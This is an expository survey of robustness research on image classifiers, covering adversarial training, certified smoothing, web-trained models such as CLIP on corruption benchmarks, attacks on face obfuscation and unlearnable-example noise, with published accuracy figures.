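| Network | Clean images | With the Perlin pattern |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 29.4% | 86.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 77.4% |
| Inception v3 | 22.3% | 73.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 20.1% | 58.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 20.1% | 45.9% |

Co and colleagues suggest that the textures work because they resemble the simple features that early layers detect. Many filters learned from photographs look like small striped patches. The filter arithmetic supports this, since a texture that matches one of ResNet-50's first filters changes that filter's output about 12 times as much as independent noise of the same strength. The texture also repeats across the image, so the same false feature appears in many places and later layers can't average it away.

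Co and colleagues note that broad patterns are easier to see than fine noise at the same limit. The adversarially trained network in the table had trained on perturbations that an attacker computes from a network's gradients. Co and colleagues think these perturbations are mostly fine-grained. The network was more vulnerable to broad textures than to fine ones, so training seems to have protected it mainly against perturbations like those it trained on.

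### Does adversarial training help against ordinary noise?

Adversarial training computes a harmful perturbation for each training image, using the current network, and trains on the result. A limit ε, usually on the change to any one pixel value, keeps the perturbation small. There is a good geometric reason to expect this to help with random noise, since it pushes the decision boundary away from the images. Ford and colleagues found that it did help on CIFAR-10-C, the version of ImageNet-C for small images. Rusak and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNet-C. These are the accuracies for the average and for some of the corruptions:

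| Test images | CIFAR-10-C, standard | CIFAR-10-C, adversarial training | ImageNet-C, standard | ImageNet-C, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All corruptions | 76.3% | 80.9% | 39.2% | 29.1% |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 27.0% | 19.1% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 26.8% | 30.8% |
| Pixelation | 74.0% | 85.3% | 44.8% | 53.4% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 45.8% | 5.8% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 39.1% | 7.8% |

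The two studies' results are more alike than their averages. In both, adversarial training raised accuracy on glass blur and pixelation and lowered it on fog and contrast, much as Gaussian noise training does. Fog and contrast account for nearly half of the total loss on ImageNet-C. The studies differ most clearly on noise, where adversarial training raised accuracy by more than 20 points on the small images and lowered it by 8 points on the large ones.

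Part of the ImageNet result reflects a general loss of accuracy that is present even without corruption. In a separate test by Rusak and colleagues, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified 60.5% of clean images correctly, compared with 75.2% for the standard network.

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, pointed out that earlier comparisons had used networks that other researchers had trained to resist attacks, without adjusting ε. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with several values of ε. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 74.6% with standard training, 82.7% with adversarial training at ε = 1/255 and 73.8% at the usual ε = 8/255. A large ε lowers accuracy on clean images, and accuracy on corrupted images falls with it.

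Rusak and colleagues' comparison included a network trained with an even larger limit. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) trained this network, a ResNet-152, with ε = 16/256 and no clean images. Changing every value in a 224×224 image by that much produces a change of length 24, more than half the length of the Gaussian noise at which a standard ResNet-50 fails. The network's accuracy on ImageNet-C was 35.0%, compared with 45.0% for a standard ResNet-152.

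Random noise tends to shrink relative to the signal in a trained network, but Xie and colleagues observed that an adversarial perturbation grows as it passes through the layers, until false activations overwhelm the real ones. To resist adversarial attacks, they added blocks that replace each feature with a weighted average of similar features elsewhere in the image. Under a ten-step attack, these blocks raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-152 from 52.5% to 55.7%.

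The size of ε explains much, but not all, of the disagreement. At 8/255, Ford and colleagues saw a gain, while Kireev and colleagues saw a slight loss. Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference to the use of a different network and different training settings. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, basic adversarial training raised accuracy on corrupted images only from 47.5% to 48.4%, even with the best settings. A well-chosen ε avoids the damage on larger images but doesn't reproduce the gains seen on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10-C, accuracy on the fog and contrast corruptions fell even with a well-chosen ε.

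Kireev and colleagues also conclude that adversarial training works better than Gaussian noise training, but their results support this only when noise is added to every training image, not when it is added to half of them. On CIFAR-10-C, accuracy was 83.4% with their best basic adversarial training, 80.5% with noise on every image and 85.0% with noise on half. On the ImageNet subset, the figures were 48.4%, 46.7% and 55.2%, in the same order. The comparison somewhat favours noise training because Gaussian noise is among the test corruptions, but it doesn't show that adversarial perturbations are the better choice.

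The gap between the two kinds of noise training comes from what Kireev and colleagues call σ-overfitting. A network trained with σ = 0.05 on every image had its lowest loss close to σ = 0.05 and a higher loss on clean images. Gaussian noise of a given σ nearly always has about the same length, so the network trains on a thin shell around each image and hardly at all on the space inside it. Adversarial training searches the whole ball up to its limit, and a network trained this way did not σ-overfit.

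They also tried perturbing the intermediate features by adding a worst-case change of limited length to the values at several layers, whether or not a real image could produce the resulting values. This raised accuracy to 84.1% on CIFAR-10-C and to 48.8% on the ImageNet subset. Combining the method with AugMix raised accuracy from AugMix's 86.6% to 88.5% on CIFAR-10-C and from 52.3% to 54.8% on the ImageNet subset.

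### When two protections exclude each other

Adjusting ε can't remove every conflict. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), Tramèr and Boneh constructed a simple task in which no classifier can resist two kinds of perturbation at once.

The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature, x₀, equals y with probability p₀ of at least one half and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak. Each follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. A single weak feature is only slightly correlated with the label, but the sum of all d predicts it well when d is large.

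One attacker may change every feature by up to 2η, which is enough to move the mean of each weak feature from η to −η. The weak features then all point to the wrong label, but x₀ hardly changes, so a classifier that relies on x₀ resists this attack. The other attacker may change the features by a total of 2, which is enough to flip x₀ but has little effect on the sum of the weak features, so a classifier that relies on that sum resists it.

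No classifier can resist both attacks. If the first attacker reverses the weak features of an input with label +1, x₀ is +1 with probability p₀ and the weak features have mean −η. The same is true if the second attacker flips x₀ in an input with label −1, so the two altered inputs follow the same distribution. Because their labels differ, any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The error rates under the two attacks therefore average at least 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

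In the earlier example with two features, training on both kinds of random noise solved the problem, but it can't here because each attacker chooses the worst change. If the first attacker had to pick the direction of each small change at random, the changes would mostly cancel in the sum of the weak features, and a classifier that used this sum would resist both attackers. The theorem is therefore about chosen perturbations, and doesn't prove that adversarial training must make a network worse on random noise or fog.

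The conflict was much milder in real networks. Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 networks on perturbations that changed each value by at most 4/255, on sparse perturbations with a limit on the total change, or on both. The standard network got every image wrong under either kind of perturbation. The network trained on the first kind had an accuracy of 71.0% against it but only about 19% against sparse perturbations. The network trained on sparse perturbations had an accuracy of 66.2% against them and 53.4% against the first kind.

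The best network trained on both kinds of attack resisted both on 61.1% of images. If resisting one kind didn't reduce resistance to the other, the figure could have been as high as 66.2%, about 5 points higher. But resisting each kind separately doesn't guarantee resistance to a mixture. A network trained on small pixel changes and on rotations and shifts had 65.7% accuracy when the attacker had to choose one kind for each image, and 56.0% when the attacker could combine them.

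### Guarantees from a vote over noisy copies

Any of these defences might withstand one attack but fail against a stronger one. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) uses random noise to prove how much change to an image its method can withstand. The method makes many copies of the image, adds new Gaussian noise to each, runs an ordinary classifier f on all of them and returns the most common answer. Random Self-Ensemble takes a similar vote but has no such proof.

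Suppose f gives the winning class on a share p_A of all possible noisy copies and the runner-up on a share p_B. Then no change to the image shorter than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result of the vote. With two classes, this simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. If p_A is only 0.8, it is 0.21.

The proof asks which classifier would be the most fragile. Suppose an attacker adds a change δ to the image, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all classifiers that give the winning class on a share p_A of the original cloud, the one that loses most has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For that classifier, the winning class keeps a share

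Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

The share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), and every other classifier keeps at least as large a share. Ford and colleagues used the same formula to estimate the original network's distance to the nearest error, an estimate that holds if the boundary is flat. Applied to the vote, the formula gives a distance within which errors are impossible, whatever the shape of the boundary.

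In practice, nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from a sample and use a cautious lower limit. The sample size restricts the radius they can guarantee. If all 1,000 noisy copies of an image get the same answer, we can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 0.62 at σ = 0.25. With 100,000 copies that all get the same answer, the radius is 0.95. A large guaranteed radius therefore requires a lot of computation for every image.

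Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly with a radius of at least a given size. Cohen and colleagues report these results on ImageNet:

| Radius | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy | Best σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

The guaranteed radii are small compared with the length of the noise, which grows in proportion to √d. At σ = 0.25, the noise has a length of about 97 before clipping, while the guaranteed radius in the first row is 0.5.

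The theorem makes no assumption about f, but the radius is useful only if f usually gives the right answer under the noise. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained f on images with Gaussian noise. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) found that a standard ResNet-50, trained without noise, had a certified accuracy of 4% at a radius of 0.5, compared with 52% for one trained with noise.

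Salman and colleagues avoided retraining the classifier by putting a denoiser in front of it, a separate network meant to remove the noise from each copy before classification. The guarantee still holds, because the denoiser and the classifier together count as f. They trained the denoiser partly to restore the clean image and partly to make the classifier give the same answer as on the clean image. The denoiser raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 4% to 33%. Without access to the classifier's weights, they trained the denoiser with stand-in networks and reached 31%. They could therefore apply the method to commercial image-recognition services from Google, Amazon and others.

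Noise training is still needed with a denoiser, but it happens in a different network from the classifier. Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each noise strength σ, so their system was as specialised to one noise strength as a noise-trained classifier. Accuracy on clean images also fell, to 60% for the version with a certified accuracy of 33%.

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, made the special denoiser unnecessary too. They are already trained on Gaussian noise of many strengths, so one model can handle different values of σ if the user picks the matching step. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes, however, that removing the noise over several steps is slow and lets errors build up until the result differs substantially from the original image. The classifier then receives images unlike those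 it trained on, even though little visible noise remains.

The guarantee from Gaussian smoothing also covers only changes up to a certain length, equally in every direction, as *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains. Researchers have extended the method to regions of other shapes. A certified radius of 0.5 usually does not cover fog or a shift of the whole picture, because those changes are much longer.

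*KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) applies the formula of Cohen and colleagues to Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, a newer design that learns the shape of its activation functions, and also tests the networks with a range of attacks. The two measurements complement each other because a certificate gives a distance within which no attack can succeed, while a successful attack gives an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error.

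## Networks trained on images collected from the web

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has had almost no noisy images in its training data, so its accuracy on ImageNet-C measures how well it classifies kinds of images it wasn't trained on. Many newer networks train on hundreds of millions of web images that nobody has sorted by hand. CLIP, for example, learns to match images with their captions, and OpenAI's original version trained on 400 million such pairs. To classify an image, CLIP picks the class name whose text features best match the image's features.

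Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms. They easily found images with similar noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage. A network trained on this collection has probably been trained on most of the corruption types in ImageNet-C, so a high score there could reflect either general robustness or training on similar images. Li and colleagues did not count the noisy images, so their search doesn't show how common such images are in the collection.

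### How much overlap explains

The same doubt arises with drawings. CLIP is much better than ImageNet networks at recognising sketches of ImageNet's classes, but its training data contain many sketches. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found that CLIP correctly classified about 35% of test sketches with no close match in its training data and up to 69% of those with a duplicate there.

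They then removed the close matches and trained CLIP again. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every web image that resembled the sketch more closely, about 8.3 million out of 201 million in all. Accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet network with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would be expected to score about 14%.

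Near-copies of the test images therefore explain little of CLIP's advantage. But the deletion left millions of other drawings in the training set. In a follow-up, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, built a classifier that separates photographs from drawings, paintings and other renditions, and used it to assemble a training set of 57 million photographs. These are the accuracies of CLIP models trained on sets of that size, measured on cleaned-up test sets:

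| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When the training images included no renditions, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half. The loss was about as large with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so more photographs didn't make up for the missing renditions.

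Together, the two experiments show that CLIP doesn't need a near-copy of the test image but benefits greatly from training on other images in the same style. Some ability still carried over from photographs, since 17.8% accuracy is far above chance with hundreds of classes. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that a model trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

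Both experiments concern style and apply to noise only by analogy. A direct test would train a network on a web collection with every visibly noisy image removed. Neither experiment did this, and it would be hard to do well because many ordinary photographs have some grain.

### Six distortions that should be rare online

Li and colleagues took a different approach. Instead of removing familiar corruptions from the training data, they designed distortions so artificial that even a web collection should contain few examples. The resulting test set, LAION-C, has six of them at five levels each:

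| Distortion | Effect on the image | Mildest to strongest level |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar average colour | Tile size 4 to 28 |
| Glitched | Shifts blocks sideways, separates the colour channels and adds horizontal lines | 4 to 20 blocks |
| Vertical Lines | Redraws the image as short, bent lines in the local average colour | 224 to 60 columns |
| Geometric Shapes | Covers the image with squares, circles and stars | 150 to 1,000 shapes |
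| Stickers | Pastes on 16×16-pixel pieces of other photographs | 100 to 1,200 pieces |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Changes the brightness of cells in a 14×14 grid in a checkerboard pattern | By 50 to as much as 255, on a scale of 0 to 255 |

None of these is random pixel noise. LAION-C tests the broader claim that a network can handle only what it has trained on.

Li and colleagues chose 273 images from ImageNet's validation set for each of 16 everyday categories and distorted them to produce 131,040 images. They set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer did no better than chance (6.25%).

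Li and colleagues give three kinds of evidence that their distortions are less familiar than ImageNet-C's. One is that a search of LAION-400M easily turned up images resembling ImageNet-C. Another is that the better networks all reached similar, high scores on a version of ImageNet-C with LAION-C's 16 categories, but lower and much more varied scores on LAION-C. The difference in scores is weak evidence by itself, because an object almost entirely covered by stickers is hard to recognise however many stickers were in a network's training images.

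The remaining evidence is a distance between sets of images, the Fréchet inception distance. It compares the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the features that a network computes for each set:

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

Measured with features from a CLIP model, the distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. Part of both distances must come from the difference in subject matter between ImageNet and the web. Without a figure for undistorted ImageNet images, we can't tell how much of the 40 is due to corruption. But the gap between 40 and 70 suggests that LAION-C's distortions are further than ImageNet-C's from the training images of web-trained networks.

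### Networks compared with people

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, including convolutional ones, and two general-purpose AI models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also tested 19 students, who completed 11,400 trials in a darkened room. Each student saw an image for 2.5 seconds, compared with 200 milliseconds in the 2018 study by Geirhos and colleagues, and then had 2 seconds to choose a category.

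These are some of the accuracies in per cent, averaged over the five levels:

| | Mosaic | Glitched | Vertical Lines | Stickers | Shapes | Checkerboard | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-Giant (transformer) | 48.8 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 53.4 | 81.0 | 97.2 | 67.5 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL (convolutional, web images) | 53.0 | 71.8 | 53.4 | 20.8 | 52.2 | 77.4 | 54.8 |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional, ImageNet only) | 28.0 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 7.0 | 21.2 | 23.4 | 19.9 |
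| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 65.1 | 45.4 | 36.5 | 54.2 | 80.1 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.9 | 46.2 | 37.0 | 38.1 | 60.9 | 84.4 | 50.2 |
| Best person | 58.0 | 78.7 | 55.3 | 35.7 | 40.4 | 63.4 | 55.2 |
| Average person | 50.8 | 71.0 | 43.6 | 29.1 | 34.3 | 53.1 | 47.0 |

ConvNeXt-XXL was trained first as a CLIP model on LAION-2B, a larger web collection, and then on ImageNet. It beat the average person on five of the six distortions and nearly matched the best people overall. People were clearly more accurate only on Mosaic. On Glitched, another EVA model reached 78.2%, half a percentage point below the best person.

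Comparing the best people with the best networks slightly favors the networks. Each student saw only two distortions, so the best person on each distortion is the best of about six, while the best network is the best of dozens. That could explain a small lead, but hardly the 12 points by which EVA-Giant, a single network, beats the best people's average.

Networks and people still made different mistakes. Li and colleagues measured this with

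κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of images on which a network and a person are both right or both wrong, and p_e is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. If both are right 60% of the time, p_e is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A κ of 0.4 then means that they agree on 71% of images, compared with 52% by chance. No network's κ was above about 0.45, so these networks apparently reach human accuracy by using different information.

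### What training on the exact distortion adds

To check that their images were solvable, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large vision transformer, ViT-Huge, on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the same six distortions. It had already trained on LAION-2B and ImageNet. These are its accuracies before and after:

| Test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
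| Vertical Lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Undistorted | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Exposure to distorted images matters a lot, even for a network trained on about two billion images. With exposure, accuracy at the strongest level of Vertical Lines rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. The distorted images contained the information needed to classify them, but the network hadn't learned to use it. The gain can't come from learning the 16 categories better, because the network was already almost perfect on undistorted images.

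In the "before" column, the network's worst result, 24.6% on Stickers, is about four times the chance level, and its accuracy on Luminance Checkerboard left little room for improvement. The claim that networks learn only the perturbations in their training data is therefore too strong for a network like this. The 2018 networks did little better than chance on a type of noise left out of their training, but that noise was very strong, while the averages here include mild levels.

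Even ResNet-50, trained without any web images, scored at least three times the chance level on every distortion except Stickers, where its 7.0% was barely above chance. The gap between ResNet-50's 19.9% and ConvNeXt-XXL's 54.8% is therefore better evidence than above-chance accuracy that something in the newer networks' design or training carries over to unfamiliar distortions.

The ranking of the networks supports this too. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between ImageNet-C and LAION-C accuracy was 0.66, so in about 83% of pairs, the model that did better on ImageNet-C also did better on LAION-C. If high scores on ImageNet-C reflected only exposure to its corruptions, they should be much less predictive of scores on LAION-C.

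### Hidden exposure and background cues

Some of the networks may have been trained on images like those in LAION-C. Li and colleagues based the Glitched distortion on a publicly available program for making glitch art, so similar pictures are probably online. Mosaics made of small photographs are also common. Searching LAION for the six new distortions, as was done for those in ImageNet-C, would help show whether the networks had seen similar images.

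Exposure can also come from the training method. The EVA models learn partly by filling in hidden parts of images, which Li and colleagues suggest is one reason they do well on objects covered by shapes or stickers. This can't be the whole reason, because BEiT v2, which also trains on partly hidden images, scored 43.8% on Stickers but only 11.8% on Geometric Shapes.

A network may classify covered objects accurately without recognising them. Stickers hide on average 66% of the object at the mildest level and 92% at the strongest. Li and colleagues think that some networks use the visible background instead, as if guessing "fish" from a patch of water. This ability can still work on images with types of damage that were absent from training, but it would fail if the object appeared in an unusual place.

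Background cues explain the results less convincingly for Luminance Checkerboard, which changes the brightness of the object without covering it. The best network scored 98.6% on this test, compared with 63.4% for the best person. Li and colleagues suggest that vision transformers do well because they process an image in patches and can extract information from light and dark regions separately.

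### Architecture or training data

The gap between ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-XXL doesn't isolate the effect of web images, because the networks also differ in size, design and training recipe. Other scores from Li and colleagues help to separate these factors:

| Network | Type | Main source of training images | LAION-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Huge | Transformer | LAION-2B | 57.3% |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | Convolutional | LAION-2B | 54.8% |
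| ViT-Base, 16-pixel patches | Transformer | ImageNet-21k | 47.1% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Convolutional | LAION-2B | 42.3% |
| ViT-Base, 32-pixel patches | Transformer | LAION-2B | 36.4% |

A transformer trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, did better than two "base"-size networks trained on web images, so web images alone don't guarantee robustness. Size also seems to matter, since ConvNeXt-XXL beat ConvNeXt-Base by 12.5 points when both trained mainly on images from the same source. The two largest LAION-trained networks in the table are within 3 points of each other, which suggests that convolution is not much of a disadvantage at this scale.

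Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, compared OpenAI's CLIP models, which share their original training data but have different image networks. They took two images of different classes and gradually blended in only the coarse or only the fine detail of the second. They then measured how much the class scores changed for a given length of change. After fine-tuning, the sensitivities were:

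| Image network in CLIP | Coarse detail | Fine detail |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 2.64 | 0.83 |
| ResNet-50 | 3.28 | 2.06 |
| ResNet-101 | 4.24 | 7.45 |

ResNet-101 was nine times as sensitive to fine detail as the transformer. This would be a disadvantage on noisy images, because Gaussian noise is strongest relative to a photograph in the fine detail, but the table doesn't measure accuracy on such images. The two convolutional networks also differ from each other more than ResNet-50 differs from the transformer, so the results don't show a simple contrast between two types of network.

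Architecture can change this sensitivity without new training images. When Chang and colleagues replaced ResNet-101's ReLUs with a smoother function before fine-tuning, its sensitivity to fine detail fell from 7.45 to 3.00, while that to coarse detail hardly changed. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 84 CLIP models in which the design of the image network also made a large difference to how the models handled blur.

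### Random noise in recent models

Random noise can still lower the accuracy of networks trained on web images. In *SWORDBENCH*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP with a transformer image network on ten ImageNet classes, including tractor, pizza and goldfish. Gaussian noise visibly lowered accuracy starting at ImageNet-C severity 3 (σ = 0.18), and shot noise did so starting at severity 4. Of the 19 corruptions tested, only these two consistently lowered accuracy in all the networks, which also included the vision models DINOv2 and SigLIP.

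The web contains many noisy pictures, but most of them probably have only mild grain, which would do little to prepare a network for strong noise. Similarly, training at σ = 0.05 barely helped Niblick and Kak's network at σ = 0.15. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* also cites evidence that CLIP's features for different images become more alike as corruption grows.

Multimodal models, which answer questions about images in words, seem to lose less accuracy to noise. In *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026), a model that combines CLIP with a language model scored 61.9% on a set of questions about photographs and 57.4% when the photographs had noise of severity 5. Training that included a denoising task for the model's internal image features raised these scores to 63.5% and 60.4%.

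A small drop can be misleading here, because a model can often answer without looking at the image. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, therefore also tested models with no image at all. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 90.2% with the images and 42.0% without them. They divide the accuracy lost to a corruption by the accuracy that the image adds:

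relative corruption error = (accuracy on clean images − accuracy on corrupted images) / (accuracy on clean images − accuracy without images).

A value of 100% means that the corrupted image is no more useful than no image.

Saxena and colleagues tested 11 open models from four families under 133 combinations of corruption and strength. Strong noise and compression often had little effect on the models' scores. Enlarging the image by resampling, or stretching it elastically, did far more damage, lowering scores by up to 34 points. Molmo2-8B's worst loss was 33.9 points, or 70% of what the image had contributed. Even mild glass blur lowered scores by about 8 points on average.

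Familiarity explains some of these results better than others. Turning the image upside down did more damage than all but three of the 42 corruptions at their highest strength. Upside-down photographs are rare online, while noisy and compressed ones are common. But resized images are also very common online, so lack of exposure does not explain the damage from resampling well.

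## Adding noise on purpose to make a classifier fail

Some people alter images because they want a classifier to fail. YouTube offers to blur faces in videos so that nobody can identify protesters, and researchers have tried to make photographs useless as training data by adding faint noise to them. Whether this works depends largely on whether the classifier's owner can retrain it on similarly altered images, which may recover most of the lost accuracy.

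### Blurred, pixelated and encrypted images

In *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning*, McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov (2016) trained convolutional networks directly on images obscured by methods including pixelation and P3. Pixelation divides an image into squares and fills each with its average colour. P3, a photo-sharing system, encrypts part of a JPEG file. JPEG describes each block of 8×8 pixels as a sum of 64 wave patterns, and P3 hides the block's average brightness and every wave stronger than a chosen threshold. Its designers recommend thresholds between 10 and 20, and a threshold of 1 hides the most.

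The researchers trained a separate network for each method and tested it on new images obscured in the same way:

| Images | Guessing | Clear images | Pixelated, 16×16 squares | P3, threshold 20 | P3, threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10% | 98.7% | 52.1% | 79.9% | 58.5% |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 10% | 89.6% | 31.8% | 74.6% | 33.2% |
| Faces of 40 people | 2.5% | 95.0% | 96.3% | 97.5% | 83.8% |
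| Faces of 530 celebrities | 0.19% | 75.5% | 57.6% | 40.0% | 17.4% |

The effect of pixelation depends on the size of the squares relative to the image. Squares of 16×16 pixels reduce a CIFAR-10 image to four squares of solid colour, but they leave a 14×14 grid of squares in the celebrity photographs. The set of 40 people has 80 test photographs, so the apparent gain from pixelation is a single photograph. On the same faces blurred by YouTube, a retrained network was right 57.8% of the time, although the researchers couldn't recognise anyone by eye.

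This attack requires clear, labelled photographs of the people who might appear in the obscured image, and the method used to obscure it. A social network has both, but a stranger who wants to identify a witness in a news report may have neither.

McPherson and colleagues did not test networks trained on clear images, so their results don't show how much the retraining added. Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Blur*, provide that comparison for handwritten digits and photographed house numbers. They also tried to undo the alteration before giving the image to the fixed classifier:

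| Images | Fixed classifier | Fixed classifier, after reversal | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, strong blur | 12.9% | 58.8% | 95.8% |
| Handwritten digits, 4×4 squares left | 23.5% | 23.4% | 83.5% |
| House numbers, strong blur | 29.6% | 55.4% | 72.0% |
| House numbers, 4×4 squares left | 25.9% | 25.9% | 55.1% |
| House numbers, 2×2 squares left | 19.6% | 19.6% | 23.8% |
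| House numbers, one colour left | 19.6% | 19.6% | 19.6% |

To reverse an alteration G, they searched for an image x that minimises ‖y − G(x)‖, where y is the altered image. This works for blur, which spreads each pixel's value over its neighbours but destroys little information. It fails for pixelation because pixelating an image a second time changes nothing, so x = y already brings the distance to zero.

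Retraining helped even where reversal failed, because the average colours still contain clues to the digit. With 4×4 squares left, the retrained networks correctly classified 83.4% of the handwritten digits in the 2016 study and 83.5% in the 2025 study.

Accuracy in the last row is 19.6%, although an image of a single colour contains almost no information about the digit. Chance accuracy is probably above 10% here because the most common digit makes up 19.6% of the test set.

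Adding noise after pixelation gave a little more protection. On house numbers pixelated down to 4×4 squares, Gaussian noise of σ = 0.04 lowered accuracy after retraining from 55% to about 49%.

An attacker may be able to restore obscured images instead of retraining the classifier. In *Privacy Enhancement for Cloud-Based Few-Shot Learning* (2022), a fixed face recogniser identified 68.12% of clear faces and 7.34% of blurred ones. After another network restored the blurred images, the recogniser identified 54.01%. In *Fantômas* (2022), Todt, Hanisch and Strufe at least partly reversed 11 of the 15 face-anonymisation methods they tested.

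Hanisch, Todt and colleagues (2023), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, argue that tests with a fixed recogniser greatly overestimate how well altering a photograph protects people from being identified. They tried to identify 1,000 people from altered photographs. For nearly every method of alteration, recognisers trained on clear faces were right less than 30% of the time, even when the reference photographs were also altered. A recogniser trained on altered faces was right more than 60% of the time on blurred images and on images with randomly deleted pixels.

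More noise in the training data wasn't always better. When Hanisch and colleagues added noise to recordings of how people walk, recognisers did better at two of the three noise strengths when 25% of their training data was noisy than when all of it was. This fits the earlier evidence for keeping some clean images when training with noise.

### Noise that spoils training data

Obscuring faces does little to stop anyone from training on the rest of a photograph. When Mahloujifar and colleagues obscured every detected face in ImageNet's training images, a ResNet-50 lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) wanted to go further and stop a network from learning anything useful from the images, by adding noise too faint to see.

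They changed each value in CIFAR-10's training images by at most 8/255, or 0.031, trained a ResNet-18 on them and tested it on clean images. The noise was random, adversarial (chosen to raise the network's loss) or error-minimising (chosen to lower it). Each kind came in two forms, with a new pattern for every image or one pattern shared by a whole class:

| Noise in the training images | New pattern for each image | One pattern per class |
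|---|---|---|
| Random | Little effect | Harmful, unless training stops early |
| Adversarial | Little effect | Harmful, with accuracy never above about 50% |
| Error-minimising | 19.9% accuracy | 16.4% accuracy |

Without noise, accuracy was about 95%.

Random noise is harmless when it is drawn separately for each training image, because it has no connection with the label and the network has to learn from the photograph. The same kind of noise ruins the classifier when every image in a class has the same pattern, because the network can then recognise a cat, for example, by the pattern alone.

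One weighted sum is enough to detect the noise pattern δ in most images, which is much less computation than recognising a cat takes. Random numbers drawn evenly between −0.031 and 0.031 have a standard deviation of 0.018, so a pattern of 3,072 values has a length of about 0.018 × √3072 = 1.0. Suppose a detector multiplies an image by δ, value by value, and adds up the products. The pattern contributes ‖δ‖² ≈ 1.0 to the sum. If the photograph's values vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 0.25, the photograph typically contributes 0.018 × 0.25 × √3072 = 0.25 in either direction, so the sum is usually much larger when the pattern is present.

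Dziedzic and Krishnan found that noise of this size hardly matters at test time. Shared noise lowers accuracy by giving the network an easier pattern to learn in training, which the test images then lack. Huang and colleagues confirmed this by adding one class's random pattern to clean test images of other classes. The network usually chose the pattern's class if at least 80% of the training images had contained such patterns.

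The network still learns something about the photographs before it comes to rely on the pattern, which is why stopping after about 15 passes gets round random class noise. Error-minimising noise closes that gap. Huang and colleagues alternate between training a network with weights θ and adjusting the noise, so that both reduce the loss L:

min over θ of the average of [min over δ of L(f(x + δ), y)], with no value of δ larger than 8/255.

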